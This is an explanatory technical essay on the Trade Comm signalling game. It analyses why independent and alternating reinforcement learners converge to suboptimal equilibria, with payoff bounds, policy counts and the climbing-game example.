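# Coordination failure in common-payoff trading games: why self-play settles on poor equilibria, and what has been tried

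## The trading game and the terms used to analyse it

Trade Comm is a small two-player cooperative game that researchers in multi-agent learning use as a test problem. Each player holds an item that the other cannot see. Each sends one signal, and then both privately write down the trade they want. Either both players score or neither does. A person can work out a perfect way to play in a minute or two, but standard learning programs usually settle on a worse one.

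In a version with three items (a lamp, a kettle and a clock) and three signals (red, green and blue), Alice draws the lamp and Bob draws the clock. The signals have no built-in meaning, but both players have learned the same code, in which red stands for the lamp, green for the kettle and blue for the clock. Alice signals red, and Bob hears it and signals blue, so each now knows what the other holds. Alice writes down "my lamp for your clock", Bob writes down "my clock for your lamp", and each scores one point.

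Alice is now paired with a different Bob, who sends signals by the same code but has learned to read Alice's red as the kettle and her green as the lamp. The deal and the signals (red, then blue) are the same as before. Alice again correctly writes down "my lamp for your clock", but Bob writes down "my clock for your kettle", so both score zero. Alice cannot tell from the zero whether she sent a bad signal, misread Bob's, or did everything right with the wrong partner.

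### The rules

Two numbers fix the size of the game: I, the number of different items, and U, the number of different utterances (the signals of the example). Sokota (2020), in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, sets out four steps:

1. Chance deals each player one of the I items. The two draws are independent and uniform, so the players may hold the same item, and each of the I × I possible deals has probability 1/I². Each player sees only their own item.
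2. Player 1 makes one of the U utterances, and player 2 hears it.
3. Player 2, who has now heard player 1, makes one of the U utterances, and player 1 hears it.
4. Each player privately requests one of the I × I possible trades. A trade is a pair: the item to give and the item to get.

Both players receive a reward of 1 if player 1 asks to swap their own item for player 2's and player 2 asks for the same swap from the other side. Otherwise both receive 0. Write s₁ and s₂ for the items dealt, and (g₁, w₁) and (g₂, w₂) for what each player offers to give and wants to get. Heymann and Lanctot (2024), in *Learning in Games with Progressive Hiding*, express the reward as a product of four conditions, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not. In the present notation:

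r = [g₁ = s₁] · [w₁ = s₂] · [g₂ = s₂] · [w₂ = s₁]

A single false condition makes the product zero, so three correct entries out of four earn nothing. The items have no value of their own, and neither player prefers a clock to a lamp. *Available games*, the online catalogue of the software library that includes the game, misleadingly mentions players "with different utilities", although both players always receive the same reward.

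A perfect score requires U to be at least as large as I, because player 2 must identify which of the I items player 1 holds from a single utterance. Sokota set both numbers to 15. The later conference paper *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) used 12 of each, giving 144 possible deals and 144 possible requests. In both cases the players have exactly enough utterances to name their items, and the best achievable average reward is 1.

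Heymann and Lanctot's formal version differs only in that player 2's utterance can depend on player 2's own item but not on what player 1 has just said. This does not change the best score if there are enough utterances for each item to have its own, because player 2 can then name the item without having listened first.

### Policies and equilibria

Trade Comm is a common-payoff game, which means that all players receive the same reward in every outcome. Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues (2019) call such games "identical interest games" in *OpenSpiel*. Sokota and colleagues avoid the term "cooperative game" because it has a different meaning in cooperative game theory.

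A policy is a rule that gives a player's action for everything that player may have observed. Alice's policy specifies an utterance for each item she might hold and a request for each combination of her item and the two players' utterances. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic one picks at random with fixed probabilities. Both can depend only on what the player has observed. For example, Alice cannot carry out the rule "ask for whatever Bob is holding", because she cannot see Bob's item. If she and Bob could both follow such a rule, they would win every deal without signalling.

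A joint policy consists of one policy for each player. Its value is the average reward over all deals, which for a deterministic joint policy is the number of deals it wins divided by I². The players' convention is their shared way of coding items into utterances, decoding those utterances and choosing requests. Alice and the first Bob have a perfect convention, and many others are just as good. With three items and three signals, each player has six ways to give every item its own signal. This makes 36 pairs of codes, and every pair wins all nine deals if both players know it.

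Alice's best choice of policy therefore depends on Bob's policy. With the second Bob, she wins only three of the nine deals, those in which she holds the clock. If he keeps his policy, she should switch to signalling green for the lamp and red for the kettle, which would win her all nine. This new policy is her best response, meaning a policy that earns the most against given policies of the other players. If she made the same switch with the first Bob, she would go from winning nine deals to winning three.

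A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy that no player can improve by changing only their own part. Every perfect convention in Trade Comm is a Nash equilibrium because no joint policy has a payoff above 1. More generally, a best joint policy in any common-payoff game is always an equilibrium. Chu and Halpern give a short argument for this in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy*. Suppose that a joint policy is the best there is, and that Alice could still raise her reward by changing her own part. Bob's reward is the same as hers, so the changed joint policy would give both of them a higher reward than the best one does, which is impossible. Randomising cannot raise the best payoff, because the payoff of a stochastic joint policy is a weighted average of the payoffs of deterministic ones, and an average cannot exceed its largest member. At least one of the best joint policies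 is therefore deterministic.

The converse fails, as Sokota shows with an example. Alice and Bob lose each other on the way up a mountain and have no phone service. Each must decide alone whether to return to the car or go on to the summit. The table gives the payoff that both receive.

| | Bob goes to the car | Bob goes to the summit |
|---|---|---|
| Alice goes to the car | 1 | 0 |
| Alice goes to the summit | 0 | 2 |

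Meeting at the summit is best. But if Bob is going to the car, Alice gets 1 by going there too and 0 by climbing, and the same holds for Bob if Alice is going to the car. Both going to the car is therefore a Nash equilibrium, though it pays half of what the hikers could get. An equilibrium that pays less than the best joint policy is a suboptimal equilibrium. The hike has a second one, in which each hiker goes to the car with probability 2/3 and to the summit with probability 1/3. Either choice then pays 2/3 on average against the other's policy, so neither hiker has a reason to change, and both get less than the 1 they would get by meeting at the car.

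Such an equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad. Meeting at the car is still an equilibrium when Sokota changes the payoff for meeting there to minus ten billion and the payoff for missing each other to one less than that.

The hikers' interests don't conflict, so selfishness doesn't explain their failure. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each of two suspects gains by betraying the other, and both end up worse off than if they had stayed loyal. If the hikers could talk for ten seconds, they would agree on the summit. But to switch from the car to the summit, both must change their plans, and if only one does, things get worse.

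Trade Comm also has suboptimal equilibria. In an extreme case, Alice and Bob each always offer to give an item they do not hold, so they lose every deal. Neither player can fix this alone, because one player's request cannot win while the other's is wrong. This joint policy is therefore an equilibrium worth 0, although the best joint policies are worth 1. In other equilibria, with values between 0 and 1, the players reveal some of what they hold and win some of the deals.

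A game with several equilibria poses a further difficulty, because the players may each take their part from a different one. This does no harm in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. In other games, as Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) point out in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers*, an equilibrium carries a guarantee only if everyone plays the same one. They work with correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device privately recommends a part to each player, but the players must still first agree on the distribution from which the device draws its recommendations. Alice and the second Bob had this difficulty, since each played half of a different perfect convention.

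### Reinforcement learning and self-play

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its policy by acting, receiving a reward and adjusting, without needing a description of how the game works. Sokota uses a basic method, epsilon-greedy Q-learning, for many of the thesis's comparisons. The learner keeps a table with an estimated payoff for each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability, epsilon, it takes a random one. It then adjusts the estimate for that action slightly, based on what followed. When Alice requests a trade, the estimate for that request moves towards the 0 or 1 she receives. When she signals red, the estimate for red moves towards the highest estimate among the requests she can make after Bob's reply.

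Self-play is training in which the players learn by playing with one another or with copies of themselves. In Trade Comm, Alice and Bob might start with arbitrary policies, play millions of deals and each adjust to the reward they share, without being given a code. Successes are rare at first. If both players request trades uniformly at random in the twelve-item game, both requests are right about once in 144 × 144 = 20,736 deals.

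Bob is also part of Alice's environment, and he changes as he learns. The value of signalling red when she holds a lamp depends on how Bob currently interprets red. Sokota and colleagues identify this dependence as the main difference from ordinary reinforcement learning. A lone learner in a fixed environment can calculate the value of each situation from the values of those that follow it, a technique called dynamic programming. A member of a team cannot apply this technique directly, because those values change with the teammates' policies.

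### Where the game came from and what it isolates

The game comes from OpenSpiel, a library of games and learning algorithms built mainly at DeepMind, whose catalogue is quoted above. Trade Comm is not in the list of games as of October 2019 that Lanctot and colleagues published, but Sokota took it from the library for the 2020 thesis, so it was presumably added in between. Its size was a large part of its appeal. The kind of exact planning methods Sokota wanted to scale up had solved games with fewer than ten actions, and Trade Comm has hundreds. The best possible score is also easy to see, so it is clear how far a learner falls short of it.

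Sokota studies decentralised control, in which a single designer has a simulator of the game and trains both players in advance. The designer can use any training method, including one that lets the players share information. During play, each player acts only on what that player has observed. This differs from ad hoc coordination, where someone else has built some of the partners, and from emergent communication, where a language has to arise without any learning procedure arranged beforehand. The thesis and the OpenSpiel catalogue both call Trade Comm an emergent communication game. That is a fair description of what the players do, but Sokota's experiments allow the designer to coordinate the players' training.

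Under those terms, the designer could write a perfect code for Trade Comm by hand, so the game is useful only as a test of whether a general method can find the code unaided. Such a method is needed for larger problems, where nobody knows the answer to write down. Sokota says that players cannot always tell each other everything, because in practice communication can cost too much, create a security risk, or arrive late or not at all.

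Sokota goes further and argues that decentralised control is not really game-theoretic, because the players have no opposing interests and the task is only to find the joint policy with the highest value. This is right about the goal, but equilibria still matter because many algorithms pursue it by improving each player separately, and such an algorithm can stop at any joint policy that no player can improve alone.

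The standard general model for such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the problem is cooperative because the players share a reward, and decentralised because they have separate views. The model consists of a set of players, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each player, the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state, one reward function for all players, a rule for what each player observes, and a time limit or a discount on later rewards. In Trade Comm, the state is the deal together with whatever the players have said and requested so far. Each player observes their own item and the utterances, and the only reward comes at the end. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024)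 notes that every Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so Chu and Halpern's point about randomising also applies here.

Computer scientists neither know of nor expect to find an efficient algorithm that produces even an approximately optimal joint policy in the worst case. Chu and Halpern prove a hardness result of this kind (NP-completeness) for games in which chance moves once and then each of two players moves once. They also note that the problem is trivial if one has the full payoff table, as with the hikers, because one can read off the largest entry. But the table can be too large to write out. In twelve-item Trade Comm, player 1 chooses among 12 utterances for each of 12 items, and among 144 requests for each of the 144 combinations of own item and utterance heard. Player 1 alone therefore has more than 10³²³ deterministic policies, and the table would need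 a row for each.

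## How the payoff depends on what both players reveal

The payoff that players can get from a given convention in twelve-item Trade Comm depends on how finely their utterances sort the items. A short formula gives this payoff without the full payoff table, which is too large to write out. The formula, the equilibria and most of the counts below are derived here from the rules, not quoted from a paper on the game.

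### The deals that remain after two utterances

This example adds a vase to the lamp, the kettle and the clock, and gives Alice and Bob only two signals, red and green. The sixteen possible deals fit in a grid with a row for each item Alice might hold and a column for each item Bob might hold. Both players signal red for the lamp or the kettle and green for the clock or the vase. If Alice signals red and Bob answers green, her signal rules out the clock and vase rows, and his rules out the lamp and kettle columns. Four deals remain, in which Alice has the lamp or the kettle and Bob has the clock or the vase.

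A player's utterance can depend only on their own item and on what they have already heard, so Alice's utterance removes whole rows and Bob's removes whole columns. The deals that remain therefore always form a rectangle, C₁ × C₂, where C₁ is the set of items Alice may still hold, C₂ is the set Bob may still hold, and every combination is still possible. The rows and columns need not be next to each other in the grid. Roughgarden's lecture notes, *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015), prove the same for any two parties who exchange any number of messages by a deterministic rule. In the proof, all the inputs start as one rectangle, and each message splits only the sender's side of it.

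Suppose Alice holds the lamp and the players have exchanged their two utterances. She has seen and heard the same things in every cell of the lamp's row within the rectangle, so she makes the same request in all of them. That request names one item of Bob's, so she can win at most one cell of the row. Likewise, Bob can win at most one cell of each column. The number of winning deals in the rectangle therefore cannot exceed the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller.

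The players can reach this limit if they agree beforehand on how to pair the items. In the rectangle above, they might pair the lamp with the clock and the kettle with the vase. Alice then asks for the clock if she has the lamp and for the vase if she has the kettle. Bob asks for the lamp if he has the clock and for the kettle if he has the vase, and they win two of the four deals.

Each possible pair of utterances has its own rectangle, and all I² deals are equally likely. The value of a deterministic joint policy is therefore at most

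(1/I²) × the sum, over all rectangles, of min(|C₁|, |C₂|)

where |C₁| and |C₂| are the numbers of items in the two sets. The value equals this bound if the players pair off as many items as they can in every rectangle.

### Counting groups instead of rectangles

Alice's utterances sort the items into groups, one for each utterance she uses. Let k be the number of her groups and m the number of Bob's. For any one of Alice's groups, Bob's groups together contain all I items, and the smaller side of a rectangle is never larger than Bob's side. The winning deals in that part of the grid therefore number at most I, and those in the whole grid at most k × I. Counting from Bob's side gives at most m × I. Dividing by I² leaves

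value ≤ min(k, m) / I

The players reach this bound if each divides the items into groups of equal size. If Alice has fewer groups than Bob, hers are larger, so Bob's side is the smaller one in every rectangle and the count is exactly k × I. With unequal groups, the players may fall short. Suppose there are three items, and both players use red for the lamp or the kettle and green for the clock. The four rectangles then allow 2, 1, 1 and 1 winning deals, a total of five out of nine, while the bound is six.

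Bob speaks second, so he can group his items differently depending on what Alice said. The bound still holds if m is the largest number of groups he uses after any one of her utterances.

The formula gives baselines for judging scores. The lowest is for players who fill in their requests at random, who earn 1/I⁴ on average, or one deal in 20,736 with twelve items. If each player offers the item they actually hold and guesses the other's, they earn 1/I² on average, because both guesses must be right and each has a 1/I chance.

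Alice and Bob do better if they agree on a convention, even if their messages reveal nothing useful. For instance, each can always ask for the same kind of item as their own. They then win whenever they hold the same kind of item, which happens in I of the I² deals, so they earn 1/I on average. Any other fixed pairing of the items gives the same payoff.

Fully revealing one player's item does not raise the payoff if the other player reveals nothing. Suppose Alice names her item exactly and Bob's replies carry no information. Bob knows what to ask for, but Alice still has to guess what he holds, and she is right once in I times. In the formula, k = I and m = 1, so the value is at most 1/I, the same as for a silent convention. The value reaches 1 only when both players name their items.

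The table gives these scores for four items and for the numbers of items used in published experiments: two in Heymann and Lanctot, three in Marris and colleagues, ten and twelve in the conference paper by Sokota and colleagues, and fifteen in Sokota's thesis.

| Items | Random requests, 1/I⁴ | Own item right, other guessed, 1/I² | Silent convention, or only one player informative, 1/I | Both name their items |
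|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0039 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.00005 | 0.0069 | 0.083 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.00002 | 0.0044 | 0.067 | 1 |

Sokota compares learners in the fifteen-item game with "the best joint policies that do not require coordination", which earn 1/225, and the conference paper uses the corresponding 1/144 for twelve items. Both figures are 1/I², which is correct for players who have agreed on nothing. But this baseline is easy to beat, because two players with a silent convention earn 1/I, fifteen times as much in the fifteen-item game, without passing on any information. Only a score above 1/I shows that the players are communicating, and it shows that both are. Similarly, players who average 0.6 in the twelve-item game must each be distinguishing at least eight groups of items,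 since seven groups would allow only 7/12, or about 0.58.

The formula also applies when players have fewer utterances than items. With twelve items and six utterances, neither player can form more than six groups, so the best possible score is 1/2, which they reach by using each utterance for two items.

### Two items and four items in full

With two items and two signals, there are only four deals, and the players can sort the items in five essentially different ways. The table assumes they make the best possible requests each time.

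| Alice's signals | Bob's signals | Deals won, out of 4 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for both items | The same for both items | 2 | 1/2 |
| One for each item | The same for both items | 2 | 1/2 |
| The same for both items | One for each item | 2 | 1/2 |
| One for each item | One for each item after red, the same for both after green | 3 | 3/4 |
| One for each item | One for each item | 4 | 1 |

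In the first row, the whole grid is one two-by-two rectangle, and the players can win two of its deals. In the second row, Alice has cut the grid into two strips, each one row high and two columns wide. Each strip allows one win, so the total is still two. The third row is the same with rows and columns exchanged. The fourth row is possible because Bob hears Alice before he speaks. If Alice signals red for the lamp, Bob tells her what he has and they win both lamp deals. If she signals green for the kettle, he tells her nothing and they win one of the two kettle deals. This case cannot arise in Heymann and Lanctot's version, where Bob's utterance does not depend on Alice's.

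With four items, the two-group code from the beginning of the section produces four rectangles of two rows and two columns, and each allows two wins. The players can use one rule for all of them. Each player counts their item as either the first or the second in its group (lamp and clock are first, kettle and vase second) and asks for the item with the same position in the group that the other player has signalled. They then win these eight deals:

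| | Bob: lamp | Bob: kettle | Bob: clock | Bob: vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: lamp | win | – | win | – |
| Alice: kettle | – | win | – | win |
| Alice: clock | win | – | win | – |
| Alice: vase | – | win | – | win |

Each row has two wins, one for each of Bob's groups that Alice can tell apart. Each column has two wins for the same reason, with the players' roles reversed. The next table shows the most deals out of sixteen that the players can win for each number of groups, with the best choice of group sizes.

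| | Bob has 1 group | 2 groups | 3 groups | 4 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice has 1 group | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 groups | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 groups | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| 4 groups | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |

When Alice and Bob each start with two groups, the best total is eight. It stays at eight if only one player learns to name all four of that player's items, and doubles to 16 if both players do.

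The middle entry, ten, is the only one below its bound, which is twelve. Four items don't divide into three equal groups, so each player has one group of two and two groups of one. The rectangle where the two larger groups meet allows two wins, and the other eight allow one each.

### A ladder of equilibria

Suppose Alice and Bob each sort their items into k groups of equal size, use one utterance per group, and pair off the items by position as in the four-item example. This matched convention is worth k/I. It is also a Nash equilibrium if Bob treats unused utterances properly.

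If Bob alone changes his policy, Alice still has only k groups, so the formula caps the value at k/I whatever Bob says or asks for. He therefore cannot gain, regardless of how Alice would react to signals he has never sent.

If Alice alone changes her policy, the cap is still k/I provided that Bob never uses more than k different replies. But she might send a signal she has not used before, so Bob's policy must specify how he responds to unused signals. The simplest safe rule is that he treats an unused signal exactly as he treats one of the used ones, in both his reply and his request. No such rule is needed if every signal is already in use.

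A two-item example shows what can go wrong without such a rule. Alice always signals red, Bob always answers red, and both ask for the same kind of item as their own, which earns 1/2. Suppose Bob's policy for green, which he has never heard, is to name his own item and ask for the lamp. Alice can then signal green whenever she holds the lamp. She learns Bob's item from his reply and he asks for hers, so they win every time. When she holds the kettle, she still signals red and they win half the time. Her change raises the value to 3/4, so the original joint policy was not an equilibrium.

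With twelve items, equal groups are possible for k = 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, and the corresponding equilibria are worth 1/12, 1/6, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. The players can also reach the multiples of 1/12 in between if Bob has enough utterances to name his item exactly. Alice sorts her items into k groups of any sizes, and Bob again treats unused signals like used ones. Every rectangle is then a single column with exactly one win, and there are k × I of them, so the value is k/I. Bob cannot improve on this because Alice has only k groups. Alice cannot improve on it either, because for each item Bob might hold, he asks for at most k different items of hers, however she signals. So there is an equilibrium worth each multiple of 1/I, from 1/I up to 1. At all of these equilibria except the one worth 1, a learner that improves one player at a time cannot raise the score.

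There are also equilibria off the ladder. The two-item convention worth 3/4 is an example, if Alice asks for the lamp after signalling green, whatever Bob replies. When she holds the kettle, signalling green wins her half the deals, while signalling red would win her none because Bob would then ask for the lamp. Bob cannot gain by telling her more after she signals green, because she would still ask for the lamp.

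A lower equilibrium has the same value as guessing. Both players offer the items they hold and ignore all signals, while Alice always asks for the clock and Bob always asks for the lamp. They win only when Alice has the lamp and Bob has the clock, so they earn 1/I². When Alice holds anything but the lamp, no request of hers can win, because Bob never asks for what she has. When she does hold the lamp, she learns nothing from Bob's replies and can do no better than to pick one item. Bob is in the same position. Sokota notes that in a simplified form of bridge, another test game, equilibria can score lower than the best policies without coordination. The equilibrium worth 0 in Trade Comm is another example.

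### How many policies there are, and how many are perfect

The earlier count of player 1's policies in the twelve-item game works for any number of items and utterances. It leaves out what Alice would request after sending a signal that she never sends in that situation. Without such redundant parts, the number of policies is

Alice: U^I × (I²)^(I × U)

Bob: U^(I × U) × (I²)^(I × U)

With three items and three utterances, Alice has 3²¹ policies (about ten billion) and Bob has 3²⁷ (about 7.6 trillion), which makes 3⁴⁸ joint policies. Bob has more because he can choose a different utterance for each combination of his item and Alice's signal.

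The appendix to the paper by Marris and colleagues gives a far smaller number, I⁴ deterministic policies per player, or 81 in their three-item game. This does not match the rules. They may have been counting the ways the two players can fill in their requests in a single deal, which is I⁴. The error does not affect their experiments, because they compute best responses exactly by going through the game tree, which contains every possible course of play. With three items, the tree has only 6,561 end points (9 deals × 9 pairs of utterances × 81 pairs of requests).

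Many of the policies are dominated, meaning some other policy does at least as well against every partner. For example, a player can never win by offering an item they do not hold. If both players only offer items they hold, Alice has 3¹² (531,441) policies left and Bob has 3¹⁸ (about 387 million).

To count the perfect joint policies when U = I, start with Alice's code. She can give each item its own utterance in I! ways (I factorial, the number of orders in which I things can be arranged). Bob must also give each of his items its own utterance, but he can use a different code after each of Alice's I signals, so he has (I!)^I ways to do it. Each player then knows both items, and only one request is right in each situation. The total is

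(I!)^(I+1)

For three items, this gives 1,296. The 36 perfect pairs of codes counted earlier are those in which Bob uses the same code whatever Alice has signalled.

| Items and utterances | Alice's policies | Bob's policies | Perfect joint policies | Share of all joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 8 | 1 in 524,288 |
| 3 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 7.6 × 10¹² | 1,296 | 1 in 6 × 10¹⁹ |
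| 4 | 4.7 × 10²¹ | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 7,962,624 | 1 in 5 × 10⁴³ |
| 12 | 6 × 10³²³ | 2 × 10⁴⁶⁶ | 7 × 10¹¹² | 1 in 10⁶⁷⁷ |

The number of perfect joint policies grows enormously with the size of the game, but their share of all joint policies shrinks even faster. In the three-item game, dominated policies are much of the reason this share is so small, but even when both players always offer their own items, only about one joint policy in 160 billion is perfect.

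Poor equilibria far outnumber perfect joint policies. In the three-item game, both players can request by a fixed pairing and ignore the signals when making requests. There are six pairings, and because the signals don't affect the requests, Alice can signal in any of 27 ways and Bob in any of 19,683. That makes 3,188,646 joint policies, about 2,460 for every perfect one. All of them are equilibria worth 1/3, even those in which both players name their items exactly. If Alice alone starts to listen, she learns what Bob holds, but he still requests the item that the pairing gives him. She can win only when she holds that item, and she already wins those deals.

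## Why improving one player at a time stops early

Many methods for training a team improve one player while keeping the others fixed. With Bob's policy fixed, Alice faces an ordinary one-player task, which a program can solve exactly in a small game. In Trade Comm, though, such a method can stop at a silent convention, where the players win only 1/I of the deals. Programs that learn from samples can also get stuck there for other reasons.

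### Taking turns

The simplest of these methods is alternating maximisation, also known as iterated best response or hill climbing. Sokota describes it in the thesis as a loop:

1. Give each player a starting policy.
2. Hold Bob's policy fixed and replace Alice's with a best response to it.
3. Hold Alice's new policy fixed and replace Bob's with a best response to that.
4. Repeat the last two steps until neither player can gain.

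In Trade Comm, a program finds Alice's best response by working backwards. For each item she might hold and each pair of utterances, it finds the request that wins most often against Bob. Then, for each item, it picks the utterance that leads to the most wins.

The shared payoff never falls, because each player changes only to something at least as good. The number of winning deals is a whole number between 0 and I², so with deterministic policies the payoff can improve at most 144 times in the twelve-item game. The loop ends at a joint policy that is player-by-player optimal, also called a Nash equilibrium. Its payoff, like that of the hikers' meeting at the car, can be arbitrarily far below that of the best joint policy.

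### Two items, starting from silence

Suppose the items are a lamp and a kettle, and the signals are red and green. Alice and Bob always signal red, and each asks for the same kind of item as their own, whatever signal they receive. They win when both hold lamps or both hold kettles, which happens in two of the four possible deals.

Alice tries to improve first. Bob asks for a lamp when he holds a lamp and for a kettle when he holds a kettle, so his request is wrong in both mixed deals and she can't win them whatever she does. She already wins the other two deals. The same is true for Bob on his turn, so the loop ends after two turns at half the best score.

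Whether improvement stops permanently depends on how the program handles ties. Against this Bob, 64 of Alice's 1,024 policies earn 1/2. She can send any signal, because he ignores it, and plan any request for a green reply, because she never hears one. A program that changes a policy only when it gains something will stay at silence permanently, but one that picks at random among equally good policies may escape. In 14 of the 64, Alice happens to name her item and plan a useful request for green, so Bob can gain on his next turn. With twelve items, choosing at random among tied policies would raise the number of winning deals from 12 to about 21, on average, after one turn each.

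Exploration removes this way out, because a learner that sometimes signals at random will sometimes reply green. While Bob still asks for his own kind, Alice learns that her usual request is also the best answer to green. The only ties left are in her own signals, and Bob gains nothing from better signals if her requests don't depend on his replies.

Now suppose that both players have somehow come to name their items exactly but still ask for their own kind. Their requests form a small coordination game, with these average payoffs:

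| | Bob asks for his own kind | Bob asks for the item Alice named |
|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for her own kind | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Alice asks for the item Bob named | 1/2 | 1 |

Neither player gains by being the only one to listen, because the other still asks for the wrong item in the mixed deals. But Alice loses nothing by listening either, so a little experimenting by Bob can give her a reason to do it. If he makes a random request one time in ten, Alice wins one mixed deal in forty by asking for his item, and none by asking for her own kind. With twelve items she wins only one in 1,440, which takes a learner much longer to notice. Players at this stage at least have a gradient to follow. Getting both utterances to carry information in the first place is harder.

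### Speaking, listening and trying both at once

To move beyond silence, Alice and Bob must each name their own item and use what the other says. If any of these four behaviors is missing, they win at most half the deals in the two-item game.

A formula shows what each player gains or loses along the way. Suppose the players agree on what red and green would mean if anyone used them. Let p be the probability that Alice's signal names her item correctly, and q the same for Bob's reply. Let x be the probability that Alice asks for the item Bob's reply names, instead of her own kind, and y the corresponding probability for Bob. If both always offer the item they hold, their average payoff is

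V = (1 − x)(1 − y)/2 + x(1 − y)q/2 + (1 − x)yp/2 + xypq

At silence, x and y are both 0 and V is 1/2 for any p and q, so making signals clearer doesn't raise the payoff while nobody listens. Listening to a partner who says nothing useful lowers it. If Bob's replies are random (q = 1/2) and Alice starts to follow them, the payoff drops from 1/2 to 1/4.

The more accurate the signals are, the less often Bob must listen before Alice gains by listening more. He must listen in about 12 per cent of deals if both players name their items correctly nine times in ten, but in about 77 per cent if they are right only six times in ten.

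The need for joint exploration is a separate obstacle, because a new convention earns its reward only when both players try it in the same deal. Suppose that in the twelve-item game at silence, each player makes a random request one time in ten. In a deal that the old pairing loses, both must randomly choose the right request out of 144, which happens about once in two million such deals. Even then, they learn little about signalling from the win, since the utterances before it carried no information. Alternating maximisation never lets two players experiment together, and Sokota notes that it does particularly badly in games that need simultaneous exploration.

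### Exploration and the climbing game

A partner's exploration can also make a good action look bad. The standard example is the climbing game from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998). Two players each pick one of three actions, and both receive the payoff in the table.

| | Bob: b0 | Bob: b1 | Bob: b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: a0 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
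| Alice: a1 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Alice: a2 | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is 11, which the players earn when Alice plays a0 and Bob plays b0. But early in training, both choose roughly at random. Against a random Bob, Alice earns an average of −6.33 from a0, −7.67 from a1 and 3.67 from a2. Against a random Alice, Bob averages −6.33 from b0, −5.67 from b1 and 1.67 from b2, as Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) calculate in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*. So Alice gradually moves to a2 and Bob to b2, where they earn 5.

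That pair is not an equilibrium, and the climb that gives the game its name starts there. With Alice at a2, Bob does better by switching to b1, which pays 6. With Bob at b1, Alice does better by switching to a1, which pays 7. They are then stuck. Switching to a0 alone gives Alice −30, and switching to b0 alone gives Bob the same. If Bob plays only b0 and b1, he must choose b0 at least 47 per cent of the time before a0 pays Alice more on average than a1, and occasional experiments are far rarer than that.

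Claus and Boutilier tested two kinds of Q-learner. One kept a payoff estimate for each of its own actions. The other also saw its partner's actions and kept an estimate for every pair of actions. The extra information helped little, because the second kind still chose its actions by their expected payoff against the partner's past behaviour. It could estimate a payoff of 11 for one pair and still keep playing for 7. Claus and Boutilier prove that both kinds almost surely settle at an equilibrium if exploration decreases suitably over time, but they don't guarantee that it will be the best one.

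Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium "shadowed" by another joint action when one player's deviation from the equilibrium can give a lower payoff than any single player's deviation from the other joint action. In the climbing game, the safer pair (a2, b2) shadows both equilibria. Adding players increases the noise from exploration. If each of n players explores with probability ε, at least one explores in a fraction 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ of rounds. For two players who each explore 10 per cent of the time, that is 19 per cent.

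Results depend heavily on the schedule for reducing exploration. In another of Claus and Boutilier's games, two outcomes give a reward of 10, a safe one gives 2, and the players are penalised if they aim for different good outcomes. Claus and Boutilier considered convergence to the safe outcome virtually assured with a penalty of 100. Matignon and colleagues nevertheless got plain Q-learners to a best outcome in 97 per cent of runs by tuning the schedule, although changing a single setting could ruin the result. In the climbing game, the same tuning brought plain Q-learners to the outcome with a reward of 11 in only 16 per cent of runs.

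Trade Comm has no penalties, since a failed deal scores 0. The closest equivalent to the climbing game's safe action is ignoring the signals. While both utterances are still random, players who ignore them and use a fixed pairing win 1/I of their deals, and players who both trust them win 1/I². Early rewards therefore favour ignoring the signals, a habit that later keeps the players from communicating. In the climbing game, each player's score drops sharply on the way to the best outcome. In Trade Comm, many changes make no difference to the score, and the few that would help need the partner's cooperation.

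A remedy for one trap may therefore do little for the other. In the climbing game, a player who ignored bad results would soon favour a0, because random play scores 11 in one round out of nine. In Trade Comm, a learner must first find a success before ignoring bad results can help.

### Partners who change at the same time

Alternating maximisation has the advantage that each player's partner stays fixed while that player improves. Most learning programs give up this advantage and update all players at once, because taking turns requires collecting a new batch of games after every change.

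In the opening example, the second Bob mixes up Alice's red and green. If either Alice changes her code or Bob changes his reading, they go from three winning deals to nine. If both change at once, they still win only three, with the roles of red and green exchanged, and this can repeat forever. Sokota illustrates the same cycle with two people who want to avoid each other in a two-room house but keep moving into the same room. One remedy is inertia, which Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021) use in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*. A player who could do better by changing strategy sometimes keeps the current one anyway, so eventually only one player changes.

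Slower changes cause a less obvious problem. Alice's estimate of what red is worth is an average over all the versions of Bob she has played with, including those that read red differently. In a one-player task, old experience stays valid, so learning programs store and reuse it. Here, it describes how Bob used to play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) makes this distinction precise. An independent learner faces a Markov decision process, the standard model of a one-player task, while its partners are frozen. Once they are learning too, its task resembles one only in form.

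Yongacoglu and colleagues use this distinction in their learning method. The players keep their policies fixed during long phases, so that Q-learning within each phase is sound, and change them only between phases. They experiment far more when recent results fall short of the best ones they remember. With suitable settings, the method guarantees that the players spend nearly all their time at a best joint policy in the long run.

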